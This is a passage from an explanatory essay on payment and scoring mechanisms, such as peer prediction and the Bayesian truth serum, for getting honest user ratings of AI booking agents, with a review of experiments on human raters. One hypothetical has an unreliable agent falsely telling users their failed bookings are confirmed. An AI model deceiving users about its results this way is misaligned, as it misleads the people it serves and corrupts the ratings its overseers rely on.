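A majority vote passes both agents. The surprisingly popular rule flags the unreliable one, because 40% of its users report "bad" while their average forecast is only 15%. The forecasts always lie between the shares of "bad" reports that a reliable and an unreliable agent would get, so the actual share is above the forecasts if the agent is unreliable and below them if it is reliable.

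Users' forecasts are more useful when the developer has no benchmark. A developer who already knew that reliable agents score 90% could see without them that 60% is low. But for a new and difficult kind of errand, such as booking a six-flight trip with a dog, 60% might be an excellent result, and the rule would count it in the agent's favour if users had forecast 45%.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 two-way questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The art questions most resemble the booking market, because expensive works, like unreliable agents, are rare and people know it. Each person allows for that rarity when judging an unfamiliar work, so a majority vote counts the same assumption once per voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of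 valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

The gains varied with the quality of the forecasts. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where the average forecasts for most questions were close to an even split. People who can't think of a forecast tend to say 50%, and if everyone did, the rule would give the same answers as a majority vote. In the booking example, the rule would still flag the unreliable agent as long as no more than about 70% of users forecast 50%.

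Forecasts that are too high cause a different error. If advertising convinced users that 95% of bookings succeed, the rule would flag a reliable agent with 90% "good" reports. A rival could cause the same error by submitting inflated forecasts. Prelec and colleagues suggest BTS payments as a defence against dishonest forecasts, but those payments wouldn't correct forecasts from users who sincerely believe the advertising.

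The rule also depends on some users knowing the truth. Suppose the unreliable agent tells everyone that their booking is confirmed, and three-quarters of the users whose bookings failed believe it. Then 10% of all users report "bad" and 90% report "good", the same as for a reliable agent. If users make the same forecasts as before, the average forecast is again 87%, and the rule passes the agent. The rule would detect the deception only if the deceived users overestimated how many others would report "good", as people do with Philadelphia.

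When a question has more than two possible answers, as with star ratings, several of them may be chosen more often than people forecast. Prelec and colleagues give an extended rule for this case, which also compares what the people who chose each answer forecast for the other answers. The rule requires that the people who choose an answer believe in it more strongly than everyone else does.

Small groups make the rule less reliable. In simulations with ideal raters, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. The surprisingly popular answer was almost always right in large groups, but with 30 raters and 50 questions, its advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only about 40% of the simulated studies. A developer comparing a few agents with 30 raters each might not be able to tell whether the rule helped.

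The rule does not always need a second question. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies it to answers from several language models and calculates the expected shares from how one model's answer predicts another's. A developer could try the same with users who have rated many of the same agents, but few travellers have done so.

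## Can raters collude, and can the payment rule stop them?

Under the original peer prediction rule, users who all report "good" earn 97 cents each, compared with an average of 75 cents for honest reporting. No colluder gains by deviating, because reporting "bad" when the peer reports "good" earns only 74 cents. All users reporting "bad" is also an equilibrium, but it pays only 19 cents each.

The robust Bayesian truth serum has the same weakness. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) notes that it pays its highest reward when all users agree. If all users write "good" and forecast that 100% of the others will too, each gets the full two dollars, while honest users get about $1.74 on average. The original Bayesian truth serum pays users who collude this way nothing, but it needs a large group.

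### Why changing the prices is not enough

The developer could try to make "good" less profitable by subtracting a dollar whenever a user's peer reports "good." This wouldn't change anyone's incentive to be honest, because users can't control what their peers report. Users who all write "good" would then lose 3 cents each, but honest users would lose 9 cents on average, and users who all write "bad" would still earn 19 cents.

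Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain why colluders can always earn more than honest users when there are two possible answers and each report is compared with one peer's. For honesty to pay, a report that matches the peer's must earn more than one that doesn't, whichever answer the peer gives. Honest users sometimes fail to match, so their average payment is always lower than the payment for matching on one of the two answers. Colluders only have to find out which answer that is and all report it.

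More elaborate rules can make collusion less profitable, but any rule that only compares reports has at least one uninformative equilibrium. If nobody else's answers depend on their experience, a user's own experience doesn't help predict those answers, so the user has no reason to look at the result. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, therefore aim for rules under which such equilibria pay less than honesty. They worry that a badly chosen payment could teach people who would otherwise have been honest to collude.

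### Checking against several peers

Even very good services sometimes fail, so unanimous praise is slightly suspicious. Jurca and Faltings therefore score each report against at least three others and pay the most when all but one of those others agree with it.

In the booking market, with groups of four users, the developer could pay

- 71 cents for "good" if exactly two of the other three report "good";
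- $1.31 for "bad" if exactly two of the other three report "bad";
- a token amount, such as a cent, to anyone who disagrees with three unanimous peers;
- nothing otherwise.

Honesty then pays 11 to 12 cents more than lying, as under the original rule. If all four write "good", they earn nothing, and any one of them could earn a cent by writing "bad". Honest users average 19 cents, but they have to accept a rule that looks odd, because it pays none of them in the 59% of groups where all four have good experiences.

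These payments stop collusion among users who all follow the same strategy, but users who can coordinate on different roles have a better option. Three always write "good" and one always writes "bad". The three earn 71 cents each, the fourth earns a cent, and none of them gains by switching. The developer can break up this arrangement by paying the cent for unanimity instead of dissent, because the fourth user would then rather join the others. Always giving the same answer becomes an equilibrium again, but it pays only a cent.

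Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment rule removes every dishonest equilibrium when users can agree in advance to follow different reporting strategies. A rule can still ensure that at least one colluder earns less than if everyone reported honestly, and that person may refuse to take part. This protection disappears if the others share their earnings with that person, and friends who rate many agents together could take turns earning less.

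Payments also fail if users talk to each other after their bookings and before they report. If a user already knows what the other three will write, the payments for "good" and "bad" are fixed, so the same answer pays best whether the booking was good or bad.

Collusion is easier to prevent when fewer raters collude. In a group of four, one user who is certain to be honest is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium for the other three. A stronger aim is to make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do. Jurca and Faltings prove that this is impossible once more than half of the raters collude. In 5,000 randomly generated markets, achieving it cost almost nothing extra when fewer than a third colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that. The developer must also know the prior to calculate any of these payments.

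### Subtracting agreement across different agents

A *multi-task mechanism* compares raters across several tasks, which here are booking agents. Two users who both watched an agent fail should agree about that agent more often than about unrelated ones. Users who always write "good" agree equally often in both cases.

Dasgupta and Ghosh turned this difference into a payment for good-or-bad reports. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

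1. The developer picks an agent that the user and a peer have both rated, and pays the user a dollar if their reports match.
2. The developer picks one other agent rated by the user and a different one rated by the peer, and subtracts a dollar if those two reports match.

In the booking market, two honest users of the same agent both have a good experience with probability 0.738 and both have a bad one with probability 0.058, so they agree with probability 0.796. Two honest users of different agents agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 0.731.

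| How both users report | Match on the same agent | Match on different agents | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.796 | 0.731 | 0.065 |
| Always "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At random, with 84% "good" | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 |
| The opposite of what they experienced | 0.796 | 0.731 | 0.065 |

Users must not know which of their reports the developer will use in which step. A user whose booking failed still has a 64% chance of matching a peer on the same agent by writing "good", so paying for agreement alone rewards lying. But the developer is just as likely to compare the report with one about a different agent, where "good" matches 84% of the time and each match costs the user a dollar. Across both uses, the user gains an average of 20 cents by writing "bad" and loses 20 cents by writing "good". A satisfied user gains 4 cents by writing "good" and loses 4 cents by writing "bad".

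Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the rule for hired workers who might not bother to look at what they are judging. A worker who doesn't look earns zero on average, so checking the result and reporting honestly is worth 6.5 cents, compared with less than two cents under the original peer prediction rule. If the time a user spends checking a booking is worth 50 cents, the developer needs to multiply the payments by about 8 instead of 27. The developer also doesn't need to know the prior exactly. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays more than honesty, as long as raters don't know who their peers are.

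### Ratings with more than two grades

With more than two grades, exact matching gives raters a new opportunity to collude, because neighbouring grades tend to occur together. Suppose users can call a booking bad, fair or good. The table uses invented figures to show how much more or less often two users give each pair of grades when they used the same agent than when they used different agents.

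| | Peer says bad | Peer says fair | Peer says good |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says bad | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| User says fair | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| User says good | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.13 |

If the developer rewards only exact matches, honest users average 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.13 = 0.20. If they agree to write "bad" whenever they mean "fair", the two pairs worth 0.03 each also become matches, and the average rises to 0.26, but the developer can no longer tell the two grades apart.

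Shnayder and colleagues checked how often this could happen using 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other's work on 104 questions. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

Their alternative, *Correlated Agreement*, treats any pair of grades with a positive figure in such a table as a match. Honest users then average 0.26, the most that any way of reporting can earn. Users who merge "bad" and "fair" also average 0.26, so they neither gain nor lose by it. Shnayder and colleagues call this property *informed truthfulness*, meaning that no way of reporting pays more than honesty and reporting without looking pays less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), if no two grades have the same pattern of positive figures, a user whose peers are honest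 earns strictly more by being honest than by reporting in any other way. Here "bad" and "fair" have the same pattern, but all five patterns would differ on a five-star scale where only equal or neighbouring grades have positive figures.

The developer needs to know which grades go together but not how strongly. With many reports, the developer can estimate this from the data, at the cost of a small possible gain from lying. (The grouping method of Agarwal and colleagues, which allows for strict and lenient raters, builds on the same rule.)

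### Paying for information

Correlated Agreement is one case of a broader approach, proposed by Kong and Schoenebeck, that pays each rater the *mutual information* between their reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one person's reports reveal about another's, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. A rater can't raise it by altering their own reports without new information, a fact known as the data processing inequality. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) explains that paying raters this way can make a rule *dominantly truthful*, meaning that honesty gives the highest average payment whatever the other raters do.

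Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, however, pays a user most for reporting the opposite of what they experienced if their peer always does the same.

The difficulty is that the developer sees only a sample of reports. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, explains that no payment based on a fixed number of tasks can equal the standard measure of mutual information on average. An earlier paper by Kong, *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), avoids this problem with a different measure, based on the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For good-or-bad reports, the determinant is the chance that both say "good" times the chance that both say "bad", minus the product of the chances of the two kinds of disagreement. In the booking market, it is

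0.738 × 0.058 − 0.102 × 0.102 = 0.0324.

The rule pays in proportion to the square of the determinant. If one user wrote "good" after 60% of failed bookings, the determinant would fall to 40% of its original value and the average payment to 16%.

The developer can estimate the square from four agents that both users have rated, split into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if each user rated one agent good and the other bad, and both rated the same agent good. It scores −1 if each user rated one good and the other bad, but they chose different agents as the good one. Otherwise it scores 0. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores. Two users who always contradict each other therefore earn as much as two who always agree, so honesty remains a best choice even when the other user reports the opposite of the truth.

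Because most bookings succeed, the product is almost always zero. About one pair of users in 90 would receive or owe anything, and the average payment would be 0.4 cents per dollar at stake. To match the simpler rule's average of 6.5 cents, the developer would have to put about $15 at stake.

Kong (2026) proves that two raters choosing among *n* possible answers must share at least 2*n* tasks for any non-zero payment of this kind, so five-star ratings need at least ten. This extends the minimum of four that Aznag and colleagues found for yes-or-no reports. If one rater gives stars and the other only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the average payment to the one giving stars must be zero.

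### Can ordinary users supply enough ratings?

| Rule | Agents each user must rate | Agents shared with one peer |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh; Correlated Agreement | 2 | 1 |
| Determinant, good or bad | 4 | 4 |
| Determinant, five stars | 10 | 10 |
| Standard mutual information | No fixed number is enough | No fixed number is enough |

Few travellers could supply four shared ratings, and even two may be too many for someone who always uses the same agent. But some versions need only one report per user, as long as other people have rated other agents. Faltings describes one from 2023, which compares a user's report with a peer's report on the same agent and a third person's report on a different agent. In the booking market, it gives the user the same average gains and losses as before, 20 cents after a failed booking and 4 cents after a successful one.

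The *peer truth serum for crowdsourcing* also needs only one report from each user. It pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is across all agents. If 84% of reports are "good" and 16% are "bad", a match on "good" pays $1.19 and a match on "bad" pays $6.25. A disappointed user expects $2.27 for "bad" and 76 cents for "good", while a satisfied one expects $1.05 for "good" and 76 cents for "bad". The developer keeps the frequencies secret so that users can't all settle on the rarer answer. If everyone writes "good", its frequency is 100% and a match pays one dollar, which becomes zero if the developer subtracts a dollar from every payment.

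These versions of the payment rule suit a marketplace with many agents better than a company that offers only one. The company could compare different versions of its agent, or different types of errand, but the theory requires the tasks to look alike beforehand. Faltings also doubts that the rules suit reviews, because most rules assume people choose one way of answering and use it for every task. Reviewers can instead decide what to write after seeing each result.

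*Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023) offers a rule for a single agent with three users. One user forecasts a second user's report, sees the third user's report and then revises the forecast. The developer pays the third user according to how much their report improved the forecast. A third user who always writes "good" provides no information and earns nothing on average. The forecaster can consider details of an errand that a formula based on past ratings may miss. But the forecaster has to make two forecasts, and the three users must not talk to each other first.

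### When a higher average is not enough

All these rules make honesty pay best on average. But companies often prefer to give a badge or a bonus to users whose score passes a threshold, and then a user's chance of passing matters more to them than their average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a threshold can make honesty a poor choice even under Correlated Agreement.

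The paper's example has two raters and two tasks. If two users have both rated the same two booking agents, honest users have an 8.6% chance of scoring 1 and a 2.1% chance of scoring −1, and otherwise they score zero. A user who always writes "good" always scores zero. If users lose their "trusted reviewer" badge for any negative score, always writing "good" is safer than rating honestly.

Zhang and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee, *stochastically dominant truthfulness*. If the other users are honest, honesty must give a user at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however much they care about the difference.

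One way to meet this requirement is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as Miller and colleagues suggested for people who dislike risk. With only two possible results, maximizing the average payout also maximizes the chance of winning. But a single lottery discards most of what the developer could learn about a rater's effort from many reports. Splitting the tasks into groups and running a lottery for each recovers part of that information.

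For good-or-bad reports, Zhang and colleagues propose a rule called *enforced agreement*. The developer decides in advance how many "good" and "bad" reports a rater should have. If the quota is eight "good" reports out of ten and a rater submits nine, the developer changes one of the nine at random to "bad" before counting matches with a peer, so writing "good" more often no longer helps. In simulations based on real labelling data, the rule needed the smallest budget to get a given amount of effort from raters, but each simulated rater judged 50 tasks, far more than a traveller would. The guarantee covers only one rater deviating while the others are honest, so it doesn't protect against a group that colludes.

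Real raters may not work out the best strategy in advance, but they might learn it from their payments. Faltings reports a 2022 result by Feng, Yu and Chen about raters who adjust their answers using "no-regret" methods, which over time do about as well as the best single strategy the rater could have followed throughout. Under Correlated Agreement, a family of these methods leads raters to answer honestly. Experiments are needed to test whether people learn this way, and the laboratory evidence on coordination is mixed.

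### Collusion that no comparison of reports can prevent

If all users write "bad" for good outcomes and "good" for bad ones, their reports match each other exactly as often as honest reports would, so no rule that uses only the reports can tell the two groups apart. Shnayder and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because it takes coordination and pays no more than honesty. It is also easy to detect with a little outside knowledge. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) shows that, in its setting, it is enough to know whether more or fewer than half of the true answers are positive. For example, a developer who knows that most bookings succeed would notice if 84% of the reports were "bad".

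A more profitable plan exploits the fact that agents have names, so raters can tell them apart. Suppose users agree to write "good" for agents whose names begin with A to M and "bad" for the rest, and that half the agents fall into each group. They would always match on the same agent and match half the time on different ones, which earns 50 cents each, compared with 6.5 cents for honesty. Liu and colleagues note that when raters share side information of this kind, no rule can guarantee honest reports without access to the truth. (An agent's confident closing message can serve the same purpose without any agreement between users.)

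Fake accounts make such a plan easier, because one person can control many raters. In the booking market, fake accounts using the alphabet plan would earn nothing when compared with honest users but 50 cents when compared with each other. The plan pays more than honest reporting once one person controls about 13% of the accounts, and that person doesn't have to look at any bookings. Paying only for reports on verified bookings would make the plan more expensive.

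In theory, Jurca and Faltings's payment rule can deter lying even by someone who controls every account but one, if the remaining account's report is honest. But the payments can be extremely high, and their model assumes that there is a real experience to report from each false account.

No payment rule can prevent collusion if all the raters take part and can pay each other. The group can choose whichever reports earn the most in total and divide the money so that nobody wants to leave. The rules also don't account for a seller who pays for good reviews.

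A small amount of trusted information helps against groups that are only after the developer's money. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if there is any chance that each task has an honest and reasonably accurate rater, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium under their rule, even if the developer doesn't know who that rater is. Faltings describes a scheme in which auditing just one task can make honesty each rater's best choice, whatever the others do.

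## Do these mechanisms make real people more honest?

Since 2010, researchers have tried peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) on more than 10,000 people. They reported on sweets, coin flips, unfamiliar names and their own opinions, but none judged an AI agent. In the main experiment on peer prediction, people scored by peer prediction were much less honest than people who received a flat fee. BTS often made people more honest, but it failed in two carefully planned tests, and the scoring rule may have had little to do with its successes.

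### A game with the payments on display

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled experiment on how people behave under peer prediction. They recruited players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at type A and 70% at type B, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one sweet. A clown then asks each child which kind they got, and pays them according to what they and the others claim. The house represents the booking agent, the sweet a user's experience, and the clown the developer.

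Players could see what each combination of claims would pay, and they had to pass a quiz before starting. They then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same group. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. 1,988 people played 861 games, and Gao and colleagues analysed the 824 in which everyone stayed online.

They compared four payment rules. A player's bonus was their average payment per round.

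| Payment rule | Average payment if all are honest | Payment if all give the same answer | Games that ended with a coordinated answer | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer; agreeing on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46%, on M&M's | About 5% |
| One peer; both answers pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | Under 4% |
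| Three peers; breaking unanimity pays | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, three against one | None |
| Three peers; unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2%, on M&M's | None |

The first rule has the same weakness as the original peer prediction rule, and players soon exploited it. At the start, everyone in 8% of the groups claimed M&M's whatever they had received, and by the last round this had risen to about 46% of groups. Gao and colleagues hoped that coordinating would be harder if both answers paid the same, but many groups then settled on gummy bears. In the exit survey, players said they had chosen the sweet the others were slightly more likely to get.

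The other two rules follow Jurca and Faltings's approach of scoring each report against three others. As expected from the theory, they almost eliminated blanket agreement, but players did not report honestly instead. Under the third rule, more than half of the players claimed M&M's about half the time whatever they had received, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. Under the fourth, 26% of players had settled on always claiming M&M's by the end. Players averaged 57 cents a round under that rule, more than the 50 cents they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

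The number of honest games exaggerates the failure, because a game doesn't count as honest if even one player is dishonest. Even if two-thirds of players were honest, only about one in five four-player games would be entirely honest. Individual behaviour is a better guide. About 15% of players were honest throughout under the first rule, 20% under the third and 16% under the fourth. Of another 411 people who received a flat 90 cents per round, two-thirds were honest throughout.

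A true claim took these players no more work than a false one, since the sweet appeared on their screens. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to situations where honesty takes much more effort than playing strategically. They also want to see tests in which players change partners every round, because people who play repeatedly with the same partners may behave differently. The people on flat pay played alone, so some of the difference may come from having no one else's claims to follow.

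### Telling people that honesty pays

Researchers who test BTS usually follow Prelec's suggestion not to explain it. They tell participants that a method invented at MIT will score the truthfulness of their answers, and that the highest scorers will get a bonus.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested whether BTS makes people more honest, using a list of 72 names and terms, 24 of which did not exist. In the first experiment, 133 people said which items they recognised and estimated how many others would claim to recognise each. Some learned that BTS would score their answers and that the top third would earn $25. The others had a random one-in-three chance of winning $25. Some people in each group could also earn ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

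Without BTS, offering people ten cents per item led them to claim more items, both real and made-up. People in the BTS groups claimed fewer made-up items than the control group, even when they could earn money for each, but about as many real ones. They also spent almost a minute longer on the survey. The scoring formula heavily penalised people who claimed made-up items, although it had no information about which items were real. It therefore worked as intended on people's answers, whether or not it was the reason they answered honestly.

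Other tests compared answers with a benchmark for honesty. In a later experiment, Weaver and Prelec asked people what share of their earnings they would donate, and compared the answers with what a separate group actually gave. Barrage and Lee (2010), in *A penny for your thoughts*, had students vote on donating to a public good, and compared votes that counted with votes that didn't. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each "heads" they reported. About half of honest reports would be "tails". (The figures for the two donation tests come from Lehmann's review.)

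| What people reported | Without BTS | With BTS | Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings they would donate | 77% | 47% | 44% | 91% |
| Students' votes in favour of donating | 81% | 66% | 40% | 37% |
| Coin flips that landed tails | 43% | 47% | 50% | 57% |

BTS moved the answers towards the benchmark each time, but by very different amounts. In the student vote, it worked no better than telling people that they tend to overstate their generosity. According to Lehmann, it also made a difference only for women and inexperienced participants.

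The announcement that an algorithm would detect lies, rather than the formula, probably explains the improvement in the coin flips. In theory, the formula gives someone whose coin lands tails no reason to report "tails", because a coin flip, unlike a failed booking, tells that person nothing about other people's results.

BTS may also have little to correct when people have no reason to misreport. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, used it in a large survey about health and well-being and found that it made no difference for ordinary questions. In another version, they selected an answer to each question in advance, which biases people towards that answer. BTS then led people to put more effort into the well-being questions and reduced the bias, but had no effect on the health questions. A rating form that opens with five stars already selected could create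 a similar bias.

### Two tests with designs fixed in advance

Two registered reports have tested BTS, and neither found the benefit it was designed to detect. A registered report is a study whose design a journal or review group accepts before the researchers collect their data, so a disappointing result doesn't prevent publication.

An earlier experiment by Schoenegger had found that BTS changed people's answers to four out of seven philosophical questions, on subjects such as torture and moral responsibility. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, put the same seven questions to 706 people in four groups:

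- One group received the BTS announcement and could win a £1 bonus.
- Another received only the basic fee.
- A third could win the same bonus for the "quality" of their answers.
- The last group forecast other people's answers alongside their own, as BTS requires, but could not win a bonus.

The BTS group's answers did not differ significantly from the basic-fee group's on any question, although the difference on one question only just missed significance. The study was too small to rule out weak effects, and Schoenegger and Verheyen reserve judgment on whether social scientists should use BTS. They also found weak evidence that forecasting can itself change people's answers. A developer who asks users to predict other people's ratings might therefore alter the users' own ratings.

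Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay*, asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements that they might be embarrassed to endorse, for example that some groups of people are inferior to others. The average score, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 23.1 with BTS and 25.0 with a flat fee, although the researchers had expected BTS to make people admit to more agreement. Another BTS group received any bonus from the first half of the survey before starting the second half, to show that the researchers would pay. That group averaged 22.9, so the early payment didn't help.

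Perhaps the announcement made people feel watched, so they gave more respectable answers. If so, a user who knows that an algorithm is checking their rating might give the rating they think the company wants. But Neville and Williams also consider that they may have misjudged which answers were honest. Someone who thinks carefully about whether younger people are more productive at work may sincerely decide that they are not.

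Neither study could check whether anyone was telling the truth. Schoenegger and Verheyen measured whether answers changed, and people who are already honest have no reason to change theirs. These results are therefore a stronger argument against using BTS in opinion surveys than against using it where people gain from a particular lie. Neville and Williams conclude that BTS cannot be recommended for applied psychological research until someone identifies the conditions in which it works.

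### Is it the scoring rule or the announcement?

Lehmann argues that most of these studies did not test BTS. If participants don't know how the score works, it can't influence their answers, and the researchers needn't have calculated it. Participants are responding instead to being told that honesty pays. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to psychologists' technique of telling people they are connected to a lie detector. In May 2025, two months before Neville and Williams published their results, Lehmann concluded that the method reliably makes reports more accurate.

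A 2012 survey of psychologists by John, Loewenstein and Prelec supports this argument. Psychologists who were told that BTS rewards truthful answers admitted to slightly more questionable research practices than those who weren't. The survey also asked respondents how many of the psychologists who had used these practices would admit it. Lehmann points out that BTS rewards honesty only if other people are honest. The announcement seems to have worked even though respondents who expected many psychologists to lie could not count on the formula to reward honesty.

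The payments in these studies also differed from those in the theory. Three studies (Weaver and Prelec; Frank and colleagues; Schoenegger and Verheyen) paid a fixed bonus to the top third of scorers, and Neville and Williams paid one to the top half. Lehmann objects that such bonuses badly distort the incentives, as a badge for passing a threshold can.

Frank and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the score from that of the announcement. Three groups of about 1,000 people each rolled a die five times and earned a cent for every point they reported. One group heard nothing about BTS, another heard the announcement, and a third heard the announcement and also saw the current score next to each possible answer. The announcement made reports significantly more honest. Showing the scores as well brought reports slightly closer to the pattern of honest rolls, but this difference could have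 been due to chance. Frank and colleagues accept that the announcement may have worked purely as a threat.

Like coin flips, die rolls are not a fair test of the scoring rule. In a different experiment, Frank and colleagues let people choose their own pay for a quiz, from ten cents to a dollar. Showing people the scores changed their choices considerably, with fewer asking for the full dollar and more asking for 80 cents, but nobody could tell which answers were honest. Seeing the scores before answering also lets people choose whichever answer currently pays best, regardless of what they believe.

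The best evidence for the scoring rule itself comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec paid people according to their BTS scores without explaining the payments or asking for honesty. Participants saw their scores change as they answered, and they claimed fewer made-up items as the survey went on. Lehmann accepts this as evidence that BTS can influence people through feedback. In another experiment, participants who had heard the announcement and saw their scores improved in the same way.

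The experiment without an explanation had only 27participants, according to Schoenegger and Verheyen. Those people may also have learned only that claiming to recognise strange names loses money, which is narrower than learning to be honest. Both lessons lead to the same answers in this survey, because nobody can truthfully claim to recognise a made-up name. But users of a booking agent have different experiences, so their honest answers differ. A user who noticed that "bad" had been scoring well might start writing "bad" after successful bookings too.

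Explaining the rule to people can make them less honest. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) studied a scoring rule that compares reports with a known truth, so that honesty pays best whatever other people do. When participants received clear information about the payments, more than 40% of their reports were wrong, and only 15% consistently told the truth. Peer prediction is harder to understand, because the best answer also depends on what other people report.

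A developer who gives no explanation has to rely on users' trust, and the promise that honest answers earn more may turn out to be false. In one study, energy experts forecast oil price changes. Predictions of an 11% to 25% rise and of a rise above 50% would both have received high BTS scores, but a prediction of a 26% to 50% rise would have received a negative score. Lehmann sees this as a sign that the theory's assumptions did not hold. People who discover that such promises are unreliable may stop believing them, and users paid after every errand would have many chances to find out.

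### When finding the truth takes effort

Players in the Halloween game could see the truth on their screens, but a traveller may have to phone the airline to find out whether a booking exists. An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, comes closer to the traveller's situation. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Before guessing, they could draw marbles from the true box, but each draw required extra work that earned them nothing directly.

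The researchers paid one group a flat fee and another for correct guesses. A third group joined a version of a *Bayesian market*, a relative of peer prediction in which people bet on how others will answer. The researchers explained all the payments but did not say that honesty was best. People in the market did more of the extra work than the flat-fee group but less than the group paid for correct guesses. The extra work made their guesses more accurate. This result is more encouraging than the Halloween game for a developer whose users seldom check their bookings.

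Lehmann also reports small but significant improvements from versions of the peer truth serum, which favours matches on rare answers. Radanovic and colleagues used it in 2016 with students grading each other's work in a real class, and Timko and colleagues used it in 2023 with online workers answering questions about themselves. Both teams described the rule's basic features to participants, though it isn't clear how much the participants understood.

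Rewarding people for agreeing with trusted peers can work almost as well as rewarding them for being right. In a 2021 study by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, 1,284 people forecast events. Some earned more for matching the predictions of "superforecasters", people who had proved unusually good at forecasting. This group was more accurate than people paid a flat fee and not significantly less accurate than people whose pay depended on the outcomes. A developer could similarly compare users' reports with those of trained testers who had given the same agent similar errands.

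Telling raters that honesty will maximise their reward can, on its own, also help them judge quality. Lehmann cites a 2011 experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which untrained people rated the quality of content. Those who were told this were more accurate than those under a proper scoring rule. A developer who hires raters could test a sentence in the instructions much more cheaply than a new payment system.

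### Neighbours and cash grants

A field experiment in India tested people who had something real to gain from a false report. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2022), Hussam, Rigol and Roth asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses which of their neighbours would make the best use of extra money. They gave cash grants to randomly chosen businesses and measured how profits changed.

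Neighbours were good at identifying which businesses would earn the most from extra money. The average business earned an estimated return of 9.4% a month on it, while those that neighbours placed in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. But people distorted their reports when they believed the reports would influence who received a grant. Paying people for truthful reports and asking them to report in public both helped to correct this. The payments used the robust BTS, the version for small groups, which Rigol and Roth also tested in a separate field study.

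This experiment improves on the surveys because the participants judged something that mattered to them and the researchers could compare those judgments with later profits. However, the neighbours knew each other, so anyone who exaggerated in public risked being caught. Strangers who rate a booking agent have no reputation with each other to protect, so public reporting might do much less to keep them honest.

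### Which results apply to AI agents?

Most travellers gain nothing by lying about a booking, so they are more like the flat-fee players in the Halloween game than people who earn a cent for every "heads". Introducing peer prediction could give these users a reason to think about what other people will say, when otherwise they would just describe what happened. Lehmann argues that any payment scheme has to do better than simply asking people, which usually works well.

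Payments are more useful when users would otherwise not check the result. A person can see at once whether an agent has ordered the right shoes, but may need an hour to check a tax return it prepared. The marble experiment suggests that paying users based on how their answers compare with each other's could persuade more of them to check. But paying for correct answers got people in that experiment to do even more work, so a developer who can audit some of the tax returns should probably base part of the payment on the audits.

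Coordination is less likely among scattered customers than among the Halloween players, who spent at least 20 rounds with the same two or three people and saw each other's claims. The developer can also keep users' reports secret from one another. Employees who all use the same agent at work are more like the players, because they may rate it every day and can talk to each other about which ratings earn the most.

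Frequent use also gives people more chances to learn from their scores. A programmer who rates a coding agent several times a day might respond to BTS feedback as Weaver and Prelec's participants did, but a traveller who books two trips a year would probably respond only to the announcement.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether peer prediction payments would get more users to submit ratings, because the participants had already agreed to take part.

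A developer could test whether these mechanisms make users more honest by randomly assigning users to a flat fee, a flat fee with a truthful statement that the company checks some ratings, or a peer prediction payment. Suppose that 60% of users whose bookings fail currently report "bad", and the developer wants to know whether a payment rule raises this to 70%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 350 failed bookings in each group. If 16% of bookings fail, each group would need about 2,200 bookings, and the developer would have to check the true result of every one.

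## Why do marketplace ratings drift towards the top?

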